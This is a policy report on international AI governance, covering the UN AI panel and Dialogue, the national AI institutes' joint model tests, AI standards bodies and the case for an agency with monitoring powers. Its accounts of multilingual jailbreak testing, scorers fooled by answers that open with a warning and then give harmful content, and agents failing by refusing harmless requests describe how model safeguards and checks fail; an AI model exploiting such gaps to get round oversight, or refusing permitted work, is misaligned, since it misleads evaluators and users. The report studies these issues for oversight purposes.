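The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its Co-Chairs. They have about six months to find common understandings among governments that disagree over whether the UN should be doing this. The panel is due to publish its next annual report in time for the session, and it also plans briefs on topics such as child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the Co-Chairs use the panel's work to guide their consultations. That would be sensible, because a list of missing evidence is easier to turn into requests than a list of principles.

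In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues report, the participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the US and China cooperated on specific issues, such as responding to incidents involving openly available models. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions rather than create new frameworks.

On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Resolution 79/325 provides for neither. Governments took 11 months to agree on the terms of a panel that cannot make recommendations and a meeting that cannot make decisions, so his deadline looks very optimistic. His successor will also have to decide whether to pursue the idea. The call may still help the Co-Chairs by making a request for common understandings look moderate.

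### The UN bodies and the five questions

The Dialogue is focal for governments that want a universal forum, and the vote of 117 to 2 suggests that most of them also accept the panel. The US does not accept the UN's lead, and China supports it but also helped found WAICO. The panel shares its focal position on the science of advanced AI with the International AI Safety Report, but the same person leads both, so open rivalry is unlikely.

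Capable intermediaries exist, but the UN has hardly begun to enlist them. The panel uses research that others would have produced anyway, and only the UN's own agencies, such as the ITU and UNESCO, have taken on regular work for the panel and the Dialogue. The panel most lacks first-hand knowledge of models that companies have not fully documented, and national institutes could supply it.

Nearly all the support that the panel and the Dialogue offer is ideational. A mention in the panel's report brings a study or a test method to the attention of governments around the world, and a place on the Dialogue's programme does the same for an organization. Neither body has money to give, and the panel depends on a few donors for its own work.

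The panel can withhold recognition quite easily, because it can leave out weak research without asking anyone. This is harder for the climate secretariat, which has reasons to keep its register growing. But a well-funded national institute loses little if a UN report does not cite it. The Dialogue has to be open to every government and has almost nothing to withhold.

Taking part has required little of anyone so far. Governments sent delegations, and researchers had already published their findings. This would change if the panel asked national institutes for unpublished test results that reflected badly on a domestic company, because the panel could offer only a citation in return.

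## The network of national AI institutes

National AI institutes employ people who test advanced models, which gives them the first-hand knowledge that the UN panel lacks. Nine of these institutes and the EU's AI Office have cooperated in an international network since November 2024. They have tested models together, worked out why their results differed and agreed on some methods without a lead organization above them. But Singapore and the UK have led most of the testing, and the joint tests were never meant to show whether a model was safe to release.

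### Ten members and a new name

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to launch a network of publicly backed institutes, according to Digiworld's *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes*. The network began work in San Francisco on 21 November. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists its founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that delegates also pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and nonconsensual deepfakes.

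The members have since met alongside AI summits and research conferences. In San Diego in December 2025, they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names, so the new name probably suited both. The US has stayed in the network even though it voted against the UN panel's members. In early 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published the network's first list of agreed practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

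The UK also became Network Coordinator in San Diego. The British announcement describes the job as helping to shape rigorous ways of measuring AI, and doesn't mention permanent staff or a common budget. The latest meeting was in Seoul in July 2026, when the network still had the same ten members.

China is the most important country missing from the network. India is missing too, although the network has tested models in Telugu and Hindi. Kenya is the only African member, and its place is less secure than its membership suggests. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources does not list Kenya among those at the July 2025 directors' meeting, where the network published a test that Kenyan staff had helped to write.

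### Three institutes, one model, different scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024, giving three public sets of questions to Meta's openly released model Llama 3.1 405B. They wanted to learn how to test together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* says that two of the question sets were probably too easy to be informative about the model.

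All three teams tested the model on school maths problems, showing it eight worked examples and asking it to reason step by step. The US measured 96.4% accuracy, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%. The teams then exchanged code and logs, and found that they had used different limits on answer length and different rules for extracting the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

The three institutes' results differed more on a reading test that included unanswerable questions. The US team measured a score of 82.7, Singapore's 77.5 and the UK's 73.3. This time the gap came from the prompts rather than a mistake. The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions, while the other two had used basic ones.

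A difference of a few points hardly matters on a maths test, but it would matter a great deal if a government had set a limit on how capable a model may be at something dangerous. Two institutes could disagree about whether a model exceeds the limit because of a setting that neither had thought to mention. Worse, the reading test suggests that an institute that puts less effort into its instructions will tend to find models less capable, and so apparently safer.

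### Ten languages

For the Paris summit in February 2025, the network tested two more open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore and Japan led this part of the exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Japan and Australia reran them in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether the computing set-up affected the results. An AI model scored the answers, and speakers of each language checked the scores.

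On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English and were weakest against jailbreaking. However, both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages. The automated scorer's ratings differed from human ratings on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. It often misjudged answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

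In the absence of a Chinese institute, Canadian staff judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to tempt the model into infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

The UK led a separate cybersecurity test of Mistral Large, using a public set of 40 hacking tasks called Cybench and a set that France had developed internally. The network had learned from its first exercise within about three months. This time the institutes agreed on prompts beforehand and all used the UK's Inspect software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this with faster review and more robust results.

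### Agents, and then guidance

In July 2025 the network published a test of AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. The institutes had again changed their method, using two AI scorers instead of one and hiding the automated verdicts from the human reviewers so as not to influence them.

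The larger of the two models passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools, so these figures do not measure safety alone. The AI scorers disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the scorer and the language. They usually did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. France tried a simpler set of instructions for the scorer. Korea found that larger models generally passed more often, with one exception it could not explain.

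The British, EU and Australian teams also ran hacking tasks on two open models, changing one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. Ten attempts at a task were hardly more informative than five, and doubling the amount of text the models could process barely improved their success. These results suggest where a common protocol could help institutes with little money save. Newer agents can work on a task for much longer, though, so the result on text limits may already be out of date.

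Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for joint tests that the network had published by October 2026 and found only these three. The network has meanwhile turned to written guidance, starting with *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), which explains how outside testers should choose existing tests, run them and fix errors. It covers only tests that a computer can score. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agents, and whether a model helps people do something they otherwise could not, and it does not explain how to interpret results. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

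Companies have taken some notice. In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, cited joint testing led by Singapore as evidence that safeguards can weaken outside English.

### A few institutes do most of the testing

Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in the three exercises. The report on the first exercise names only its three leaders, so the other members' roles in it are unknown. Members that led all or part of an exercise also ran models in it. Those marked "contributed" did other work, such as translating prompts, checking answers or writing tasks.

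| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led | Led | Led |
| UK | Led | Led | Led |
| US | Led | Contributed | Did not take part |
| Japan | Unknown | Led | Contributed |
| Australia | Unknown | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | Unknown | Contributed | Ran models |
| South Korea | Unknown | Contributed | Ran models |
| EU AI Office | Unknown | Contributed | Ran models |
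| Canada | Unknown | Contributed | Contributed |
| Kenya | Unknown | Contributed | Contributed |

Singapore and the UK also supplied the software the network used for most of its tests. The table understates what the US can do. The American institute did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, but the network used its version of Cybench. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes how the American and British institutes jointly tested o1 during a limited period of access before its release in December 2024, outside the network's joint exercises. ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reports that the two institutes had signed an agreement earlier that year on shared tests and possible staff exchanges.

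The EU AI Office has done less of the testing but enforces a binding law, the AI Act. *Global Rules After the Midterms* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Office briefed an advisory forum on its enforcement of the Act, and the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Most other institutes depend on developers' cooperation. The network's technical skill and legal power are therefore largely in different institutions.

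Kenya has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing. Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks and scored them by Singapore's own rules. Canada has not run models in any of the exercises either, so a lack of money cannot fully explain why a country does not run them. Adan and colleagues note that the records do not show whether Kenya or Canada chose its role, and that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

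A small institute can rely on other organizations for some of its work. For the February 2025 exercise, Australia drew on researchers at five other organizations, including its national science agency and a university, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Not every country can find such researchers at home, as Australia did.

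### Who might lead the institutes

One of the earliest suggestions predates the network. In February 2024 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held a workshop with the UN's Advisory Body on AI on the Body's interim report. According to the Royal Society's *The United Nations' role in international AI governance*, a panel modelled on the UN's climate science panel might not suit such a fast-changing field, and the UN might do better to convene the AI safety institutes, promote research and share good practice. The UN might also organize future AI safety summits and coordinate minimum standards for governments to enforce. Royal Society staff wrote the summary, which does not necessarily represent the attendees' views.

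The institutes were organizing their own meetings within months, so the UN would have to offer them something other than convening. It could bring in the many countries that have no institute. Better language coverage alone would make this worthwhile, since the network has already had to test in two Indian languages without an Indian member. But the American institute is unlikely to accept direction from the UN while the US government opposes the UN's role.

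The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* (2026) proposes a federation of institutes without central control. Institutes would report incidents in a common format, exchange methods and data, and track which countries can do what. Regional networks would contribute their own expertise. The article compares this to the internet, which works because independent organizations follow shared technical standards. The comparison is too optimistic, because a computer that ignores the internet's standards cannot connect, whereas an institute that ignores a common reporting format loses very little and may avoid embarrassing a company at home. Somebody would therefore have to give institutes a reason to take part.

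A permanent secretariat would be a more modest change than a UN body. It could record how each test was run, arrange translations and chase late contributions, tasks a national institute may neglect when its own government has an urgent request. The UK, as coordinator, has the skills to do this. But it has its own companies and alliances to consider, and other governments may find it hard to pay for an office that belongs to one member, as they did with the Global Partnership on AI's centres in Montreal and Paris. Common funding would help with both problems. The OECD could host the secretariat, although Kenya's weaker ties to the OECD would make that awkward.

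Membership is a separate choice. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) compares three groups through which institutes could help write standards, but the trade-offs also apply to testing. A group limited to the governments that signed the Seoul declaration would be quick and expert but have little legitimacy in other countries. A global group would be legitimate but slower and less expert. A group that included both the US and China would be expert, and its speed and legitimacy would fall between those of the other two. Fort thinks it would suit subjects that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. These groups could exist side by side, which seems right, because China could agree on whom to call when something goes wrong without joining the network. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue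 on AI* that the two governments have at least started talking.

The lead organization will have to decide how much control to keep over the resources it provides, because leverage over the institutes reduces their independence. Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African testing projects and found that teams were at most partly independent when they designed a test but did not control the computing or model access it needed. There were few cases, and the result follows partly from how the researchers defined independence. Still, an institute that expects to lose its computing time after an unwelcome finding may soften the finding. Adan and colleagues recommend funding for several years, direct access to models, and letting each participant lead part of the work. A lead organization could follow these recommendations and still set conditions at the start, such as requiring institutes to publish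 their methods.

### An illustration: a shared test for biological risk

Suppose a lead organization wants the institutes to use the same method to test whether a model gives someone with basic training in biology much more help in making a biological weapon than an internet search would.

The institutes would first need to agree on what the result is for. France's institute advises testers to begin with the decision that a test will inform, according to UK AISI. Here the decision might be whether a developer should add safeguards before release. The protocol would then fix the comparison group, the number of attempts, the limits on answer length and the scoring rules, but it should leave some freedom to change the prompts. The network's guidance recommends keeping the scoring the same across models, while allowing testers to adapt prompts when they want to know the most a model can do, as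 they would in a test for dangerous capabilities. Each institute would have to record how hard it tried to get the best performance from the model, or the gap in the 2024 reading test would reappear.

The lead organization could supply the written protocol and a practice set of harmless laboratory questions. Every institute would run the practice set on the same public model and resolve any differences in their results before going further. The lead organization could also pay for computing and for biologists to check the automated scores, funding that would matter much more to Kenya than to the UK. It could publicly recognize the institutes whose practice results agreed.

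In return, it could ask institutes to register their plans in advance, report any departures from the protocol and let another institute repeat the practice run. After the real test, it could ask for a simple result, such as whether the model fell below, near or above an agreed level.

It probably could not get the dangerous questions themselves. A good set of questions and answers would help a terrorist, and if the questions leaked, developers might train on them, deliberately or not, and make later scores meaningless. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about methods but accepts that testers should withhold this kind of material. Some of it may also be classified, in which case an institute could not lawfully show it to nine other members, let alone to China. To get around part of this problem, each institute could write a secret set of questions to the same specification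 and use it to test several public models. If the sets ranked the models in the same order, the institutes would have some reason to trust each other's results without seeing the questions.

Commercial secrecy would be harder to get around. A developer that lets one or two institutes test an unreleased model does not want eight more governments to learn what the model can do or when it will be released. Tests before release would therefore probably remain private arrangements between the developer and those institutes. The lead organization might learn only afterwards that the testers had followed the protocol, and perhaps whether the model was above the line. Even that result could be hard to obtain for a model above the line, because the institute would be telling other governments that a company in its own country had built something dangerous.

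### The five questions and the institutes

The network's ten members treat it as the main body on testing methods, and they recognize the UK as its coordinator. China and most of the countries without an institute do not accept the network or the UK in these roles, and no outside body has an obvious claim to lead the institutes.

The institutes have run three joint tests in nine months, which shows that they are willing to work together on methods. Fewer of them can run demanding tests, and the most sensitive work needs access that the US and UK have negotiated for themselves.

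A lead organization could offer computing power, translation, recognition and access to models. These would help the smaller institutes, but the strongest institutes already have most of them. The strongest would gain mainly from local languages and expertise, and from other countries accepting their results.

The lead organization could therefore most easily withhold support from the institutes whose behaviour matters least to the safety of the most advanced models. It could not reasonably exclude the American or British institute, because a network without them would lose much of its ability to test those models.

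The network has avoided asking its members for large sacrifices in the joint tests. Its full reports on the later exercises did not link results to named models, and it warned in February 2025 that the scores did not indicate whether a model was fit for release. The French and American institutes could therefore help test models from their own countries' companies without having to pass judgement on them. A shared protocol for biological risk, however, would be of little use if the institutes could not judge such models.

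## The AI standards bodies

The national AI institutes can agree within months on how to test a model, but nobody outside their network has to adopt the method. Standards bodies are much slower, but their documents have more influence because auditors certify companies against them and legislators refer to them in laws. A lead organization that wanted companies around the world to adopt common safety practices would need both the institutes and the standards bodies. It would have to persuade the standards bodies, though, and even the European Commission, which can give their work legal effect, has struggled to speed them up.

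### From proposal to vote

ISO and IEC have run a joint committee on AI, SC 42, since 2017. Its members are national standards bodies. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating members and six published documents. By June 2026, it listed 43 published documents and 49 in progress.

According to ISO, a new standard begins with a proposal. The committee's participating members have three months to vote on it. A simple majority must approve, and at least five members must actively support the work and nominate experts. A working group then writes a draft. The group's members are supposed to act as independent experts, not national delegates.

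The committee's members comment on successive drafts until they reach consensus. A wider vote of national bodies then takes another three months. The text passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. A final two-month vote under the same rules may follow. According to BIS, India's standards body, countries usually settle their positions in "mirror committees" of local experts.

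According to training material from Standard Norge, Norway's standards body, developing a standard by the default route takes up to 36 months. ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for managing AI within an organization, took slightly longer. According to the parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 set up a group in October 2019 to advise on the idea and approved a project plan a year later. ChatGPT appeared about two years into the project, and the standard was published on 18 December 2023 (IEC, 2023).

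### ITU, IEEE and the European bodies

The other standards bodies go through broadly similar stages, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, but they differ in who makes the decisions. The ITU has 194 member states, along with more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organizations. Companies help write its standards, but governments have the final say on those that affect regulation. At the IEEE, individuals and companies vote rather than countries, and Fort notes that a disproportionate share of them are American.

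The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, consist of national bodies, and their voting rules take account of each country's population. They write some standards at the European Commission's request and adopt others from ISO and IEC, with or without changes.

None of these bodies can command the others, and their leaders have limited control over what the bodies produce. Fort points out that ISO and IEC do not set their own agenda, because their members propose the projects. A lead organization that convinced ISO's president that a standard was needed would still have to convince enough national bodies to vote for it and supply experts.

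### How a voluntary standard gains force

ISO standards are voluntary, but a customer such as a hospital or government department can require its suppliers to be certified. World Trade Organization rules also encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

The EU's AI Act gives some standards a more direct legal effect. If a company follows a "harmonised" standard, which the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies can show compliance in other ways, but doing so is harder.

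This gives the Commission something valuable to offer, but the standards have been late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the delays. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and another in August 2025. In 2026, EU legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were missing. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

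*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up by agreeing to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful first vote. But the EU had made its timetable depend on volunteers, and when they were late, it had to change the law. A lead organization with no law behind it would have even less control over the schedule.

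### From a clearing house to a database

In 2024, the UN's Advisory Body on AI proposed an exchange for AI standards and an AI office that would help set it up. Governments were less ambitious. Ermert reports in *UN enters the game as a global AI governance platform* that a late draft of the Global Digital Compact left out the idea of the UN as a clearing house and called on the standards organizations to coordinate more.

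ISO, IEC and ITU already worked together as the World Standards Cooperation, and they proposed a shared database of AI standards at a summit in New Delhi in October 2024, without waiting for a UN office. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* reports that ITU set up the database with the IEEE, the AI Standards Hub and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. It opened in July 2025 with over 700 entries, more than 100 of them from the IEEE (2025). By June 2026, ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* listed more than 870.

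The database includes drafts, technical reports and guides as well as finished standards. It only links to these documents, so users may still have to buy them. Users can search by industry and by the human activity that an AI system automates, which should help a small company or a ministry find out what exists. ITU also planned a coordination committee of the contributing bodies, mainly to oversee the database.

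The three organizations held another summit in Seoul in December 2025. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) announced more than 300 participants from 65 countries, but ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) later counted about 270 from 49. Attendance was by personal invitation, according to Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* (2025). The organizations committed to considering AI's social effects, understanding how standards relate to human rights, including more people in their work, and cooperating with companies on training. They did not commit to dividing up the work or merging overlapping projects.

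ITU's *AI standards exchange database welcomes contributions* predicts that the database will help standards bodies coordinate. This is plausible, since bodies need to know about each other's projects to avoid duplicating them. But no one appears to have shown that a body has dropped or merged a project because of the database. Its growth from 700 to 870 entries could mean that the list is more complete or that there are more standards to reconcile.

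AI incident reporting would be a good test of the database. SC 42 has begun a standard for what incident reports should contain, and the OECD already has a common format for them. As an SC 42 liaison organization, the OECD can see and comment on drafts but not vote. If the two formats end up different, the database will have done little good, because both organizations knew about the overlap from the start.

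### What a lead organization could change about ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how organizations manage their use or development of AI. It has the same basic structure as ISO's standards on quality and information security, so a company that already follows those will find it familiar. An outside auditor can certify that the company has the required management system, but the certificate does not show that any particular model is safe. A developer could have clear responsibilities and a careful process for assessing risks, and still release a model that helps someone make a weapon.

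The certificate also does not bring the legal benefit of a harmonised standard in the EU. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 will have done much of the work but will not get the presumption of compliance. European standards bodies have since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, as iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) shows, but the Official Journal lists a separate standard, EN 18286. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement of that listing to 19 October. Companies that sell worldwide may therefore want to follow both. The second standard means more work for companies, but the AI Act has specific requirements that an international text from 2023 could not have covered.

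A lead organization could try to connect the certificate to test results. In June 2026, SC 42 was in the early stages of writing guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001. The guidance could advise developers of advanced models to keep results from tests that follow the national institutes' methods, and to record what they did when a model failed. Auditors would only have to check that someone competent had run the tests and that the company had acted on the results. Adding this advice to the guidance would be much easier than reopening the standard, but companies could ignore guidance more easily than a requirement.

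A lead organization could also influence which projects come first. A new project needs at least five national bodies willing to supply experts, and the support of a majority of the committee. The lead organization could look for those five bodies and pay for some of their experts' time. Because the project would still need a majority, this would work best for a subject that many members wanted but few could afford to staff.

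Poorer countries face more basic obstacles, including the price of standards. Standards New Zealand's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) lists the 51-page document at NZ$386 before tax. ISO and IEC rely partly on such sales, so they are unlikely to make all their standards free, though in 2023 SC 42 supported a request to do so for its standard on AI terminology. A lead organization with funding could pay for free access in low-income countries. It could also support "twinning", a scheme in the ISO rules (reproduced by Metanorma) that pairs two national standards bodies to build the skills of one of them.

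Access alone would not give these countries much influence over a standard's content. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* suggests working groups on how standards apply in places with limited internet access, for example. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends dedicated funding and liaison roles, and notes that small firms and Indigenous communities are also underrepresented. Funding would have to last for the several years it takes to develop a standard, because an expert who can attend only the first meeting will miss most of the decisions.

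### Connecting the institutes to the standards bodies

Fort argued in 2024 that national AI institutes should help write international standards because they combine technical expertise with government backing. She proposed that a group including both the US and China work on incident plans, and that the countries that signed the Seoul declaration set safety thresholds, which depend on how much risk a society will accept. A global group could develop shared methods for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

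The institutes' network resembles the group of Seoul signatories, but it has not set thresholds. The US and China both take part in SC 42, which Fort used as her model for the global group. The institutes have no formal place there as a group. ISO's list of the committee's liaison organizations includes the European Commission, UNESCO, the ITU, the IEEE and MLCommons (an industry association that develops AI benchmarks), but not the network or any national institute. Institute staff can take part through national standards bodies, though that makes it harder for the institutes to present a common view.

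SC 42 has started work on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and on assessing the quality of systems that generate text. Both projects were at an early stage in June 2026, so this would be a good time for the institutes to contribute what they have learned from their joint tests. A lead organization could help the network become a liaison organization and pay someone to turn the network's guidance into proposed text. Sensitive details, such as questions about biological weapons, would have to stay out of a document that anyone can buy.

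### Too slow, too close to industry, too political?

The complaint that standards bodies are slow is largely right for advanced AI. SC 42 published its main terminology standard in 2022, and by June 2026 it had not finished the amendment that adds generative AI. Nannini and colleagues note that major surveys of attacks on AI agents came too late for the drafting of the EU's cybersecurity standard. They also cite The Future Society, a think tank, which concluded that the EU's standards would probably not fully address risks from agents.

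Some of what developers need to do changes more slowly than their models. A developer will still need to keep records of its tests and decide who can stop a release, whatever its next model can do. Standards bodies could set standards for these tasks and refer to test methods that the institutes update more often. Fort notes that ISO and IEC usually revise standards every five years but that a committee can start sooner. Separating the stable parts from the test methods would probably help more than trying to speed up every committee.

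Industry influence is harder to reduce, because companies employ many of the people who understand the technology and can pay them to attend meetings. National votes give some protection against a standard that suits only a few firms, and consumer and trade union organizations have liaison status at SC 42. Neither helps much if the working group has already settled the technical details. The public often cannot see drafts. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that this has become a concern in the EU, where these texts will have legal effect.

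Rivalry between countries has affected the ITU most. Fort cites criticism that the ITU's weak safeguards let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and some large American companies have stopped taking part. China is investing heavily in standards. It has led the drafting of 78 international AI standards, according to *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026), from the Chinese news site 南方网. That number reflects China's effort more than its control, since other countries still have to approve a text, at least at ISO and IEC.

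SC 42 has so far kept both the United States and China involved. An American organization runs its secretariat and an American chairs it, while a Chinese expert led one of its five main working groups in 2024. President Trump rejected international regulation of AI at the UN in September 2026 (Digital Journal, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026), but voluntary standards are easier for his government to accept. The institutes' network has no Chinese member, so SC 42 may be the better place to agree on methods that both countries will use. It is less suitable for work that would reveal what either country's models can do.

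### Standards bodies and the five questions

No single body is the focal point for all AI standards. SC 42 has the strongest claim on general technical standards, ITU runs the shared database, and companies selling in Europe have to follow CEN and CENELEC most closely. A new lead organization would do better to work with the World Standards Cooperation than to compete with it.

The standards bodies are experienced at reaching agreement among many countries, and they have been willing to share information. They know less than the institutes about testing the most advanced models. ISO wrote the standard for identifying firms when the Financial Stability Board needed one, so standards bodies can work with a lead organization when the task suits them.

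A lead organization could offer the standards bodies money for experts and free access, test methods from the institutes, and help finding supporters for a proposal. The standards bodies would value legal recognition more, but only governments and the EU can provide it.

The Commission has real leverage because it can refuse to list a standard that falls short, but refusing delays the law further. The database includes any relevant standard that a recognized body submits, so inclusion is not much of a reward. A lead organization could more easily stop funding a project that had made no progress, but members with their own money could continue without that funding.

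Standards bodies can list their standards in a database with little effort or expense, but a body that gives up a project to a rival loses influence and possibly sales. The Seoul commitments left out the subject of giving up projects. The companies whose experts draft the standards would also bear the cost of meeting a demanding safety standard, so a lead organization should expect them to agree on record-keeping long before they agree on a test that could stop a release.

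## Arguments for a stronger agency or a looser network

So far, national institutes, standards bodies and companies have mostly cooperated on tasks that require little sacrifice. Some people conclude from this that AI needs an agency with binding powers, while others think the existing organizations cooperate well enough without a lead organization. Several governments and groups are also trying to lead at once, so there may soon be more leaders than intermediaries can follow.

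### The case for binding powers

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that international bodies might perform. Four concern research and access: supporting safety research, building agreement on opportunities and risks, developing advanced AI, and distributing it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips, data and models. The paper's co-authors include Duncan Snidal, who helped develop the theory of orchestration, and researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

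Organizations that cooperate voluntarily can do much of the work of governing AI. ISO and IEC already write standards, and the OECD and the UN panel help governments agree on the risks. Voluntary cooperation is less suited to monitoring and input controls, which are useful only if they sometimes lead to a result that somebody badly wants to avoid. For example, an inspector may find that a developer has broken an agreed limit, or a chip control may stop a government from building what its rival is building.

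Ho and colleagues also argue that monitoring and input controls would help manage rivalry between states, while setting standards and helping countries apply them would not. A government that fears falling behind will hesitate to restrain its own developers unless it can see that its rivals are doing the same. Neither a shared standard nor a lead organization's support and recognition can provide that assurance, which is the strongest argument for an agency.

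Not all monitoring requires a stronger agency. The mildest kind is self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement on climate, and companies already file the OECD's Hiroshima reports voluntarily. The Financial Action Task Force and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) go further and check how countries regulate. The most intrusive kind would be inspections of large data centres, partly modelled on the IAEA's inspections of nuclear sites. But standard-setting can also cause losses for developers once a standard specifies which models they must not release. How much a developer or a state could lose is therefore a better guide to the need for a stronger agency than the name of the function.

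Orchestration theory predicts that governments will want hard control over whatever they care about most. They have used such control for AI, but through their own laws. The US, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of certain AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the EU enforces its AI Act. National controls can make an international agency harder to create. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, report that a Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI that American export controls undermined prospects for cooperation.

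An agency would also need the right members. Ho and colleagues suggest making access to AI technology or computing power conditional on joining. States could also refuse to import AI from countries the agency had not certified, much as they refuse flights from countries without ICAO certification. This would probably work on a country with a few small developers, but it is much less likely to work on the US or China, because a country that banned American models would hurt many of its own businesses.

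Inspections raise further problems, since states may suspect each other of cheating and fear that inspectors will learn their secrets. Ho and colleagues think that automated monitoring might allow close checks of large training runs without revealing secrets, and that large runs are easier to find because they need so much computing power. But they also cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. Inspectors who watched only the largest data centres would see the newest capabilities being developed but could miss other developers reproducing slightly older ones.

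### Can the powers come later?

Defenders of orchestration can reply that a lead organization need not stay weak. Roberts and colleagues note that the IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantive powers only after governments concluded the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The WHO likewise used unofficial reports of disease for years before the 2005 International Health Regulations authorized it to do so. Both organizations already had staff and contacts when governments were ready to give them more authority.

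The IAEA is an imperfect precedent, because it was a formal agency with its own statute from the start. Roberts and colleagues add that governments agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous but do not agree on whether AI threatens human survival. The Carnegie Endowment paper points out that the US and the Soviet Union eventually accepted restraint because each could destroy the other, and that AI has no equivalent yet. UNEP is a less encouraging precedent, because governments have repeatedly declined to turn it into an agency over the past 25 years, which suggests that weak bodies do not grow stronger just by lasting.

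A weak body may also make it harder to create a stronger one, as Cihon and colleagues warn. The evidence on this is mixed. The Financial Stability Forum did not stop the G20 from creating a stronger board in 2009, and probably helped. But whenever governments discussed a world environment agency, they chose the easier option of improving UNEP. The G20 may have acted differently because it had just been through a financial crisis. If so, a weak lead organization for AI would do the most harm in the years before a crisis, when governments could point to it as proof that they were already acting.

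A lead organization could reduce this danger by publishing the requests that developers, institutes and governments refuse. If developers refused access for a particular kind of test year after year, that would be evidence that the test needed legal backing. Governments could also set a date for deciding whether to hand such tasks to an agency. They could still ignore the published refusals or postpone the decision, but they would find it harder to claim that voluntary cooperation was working.

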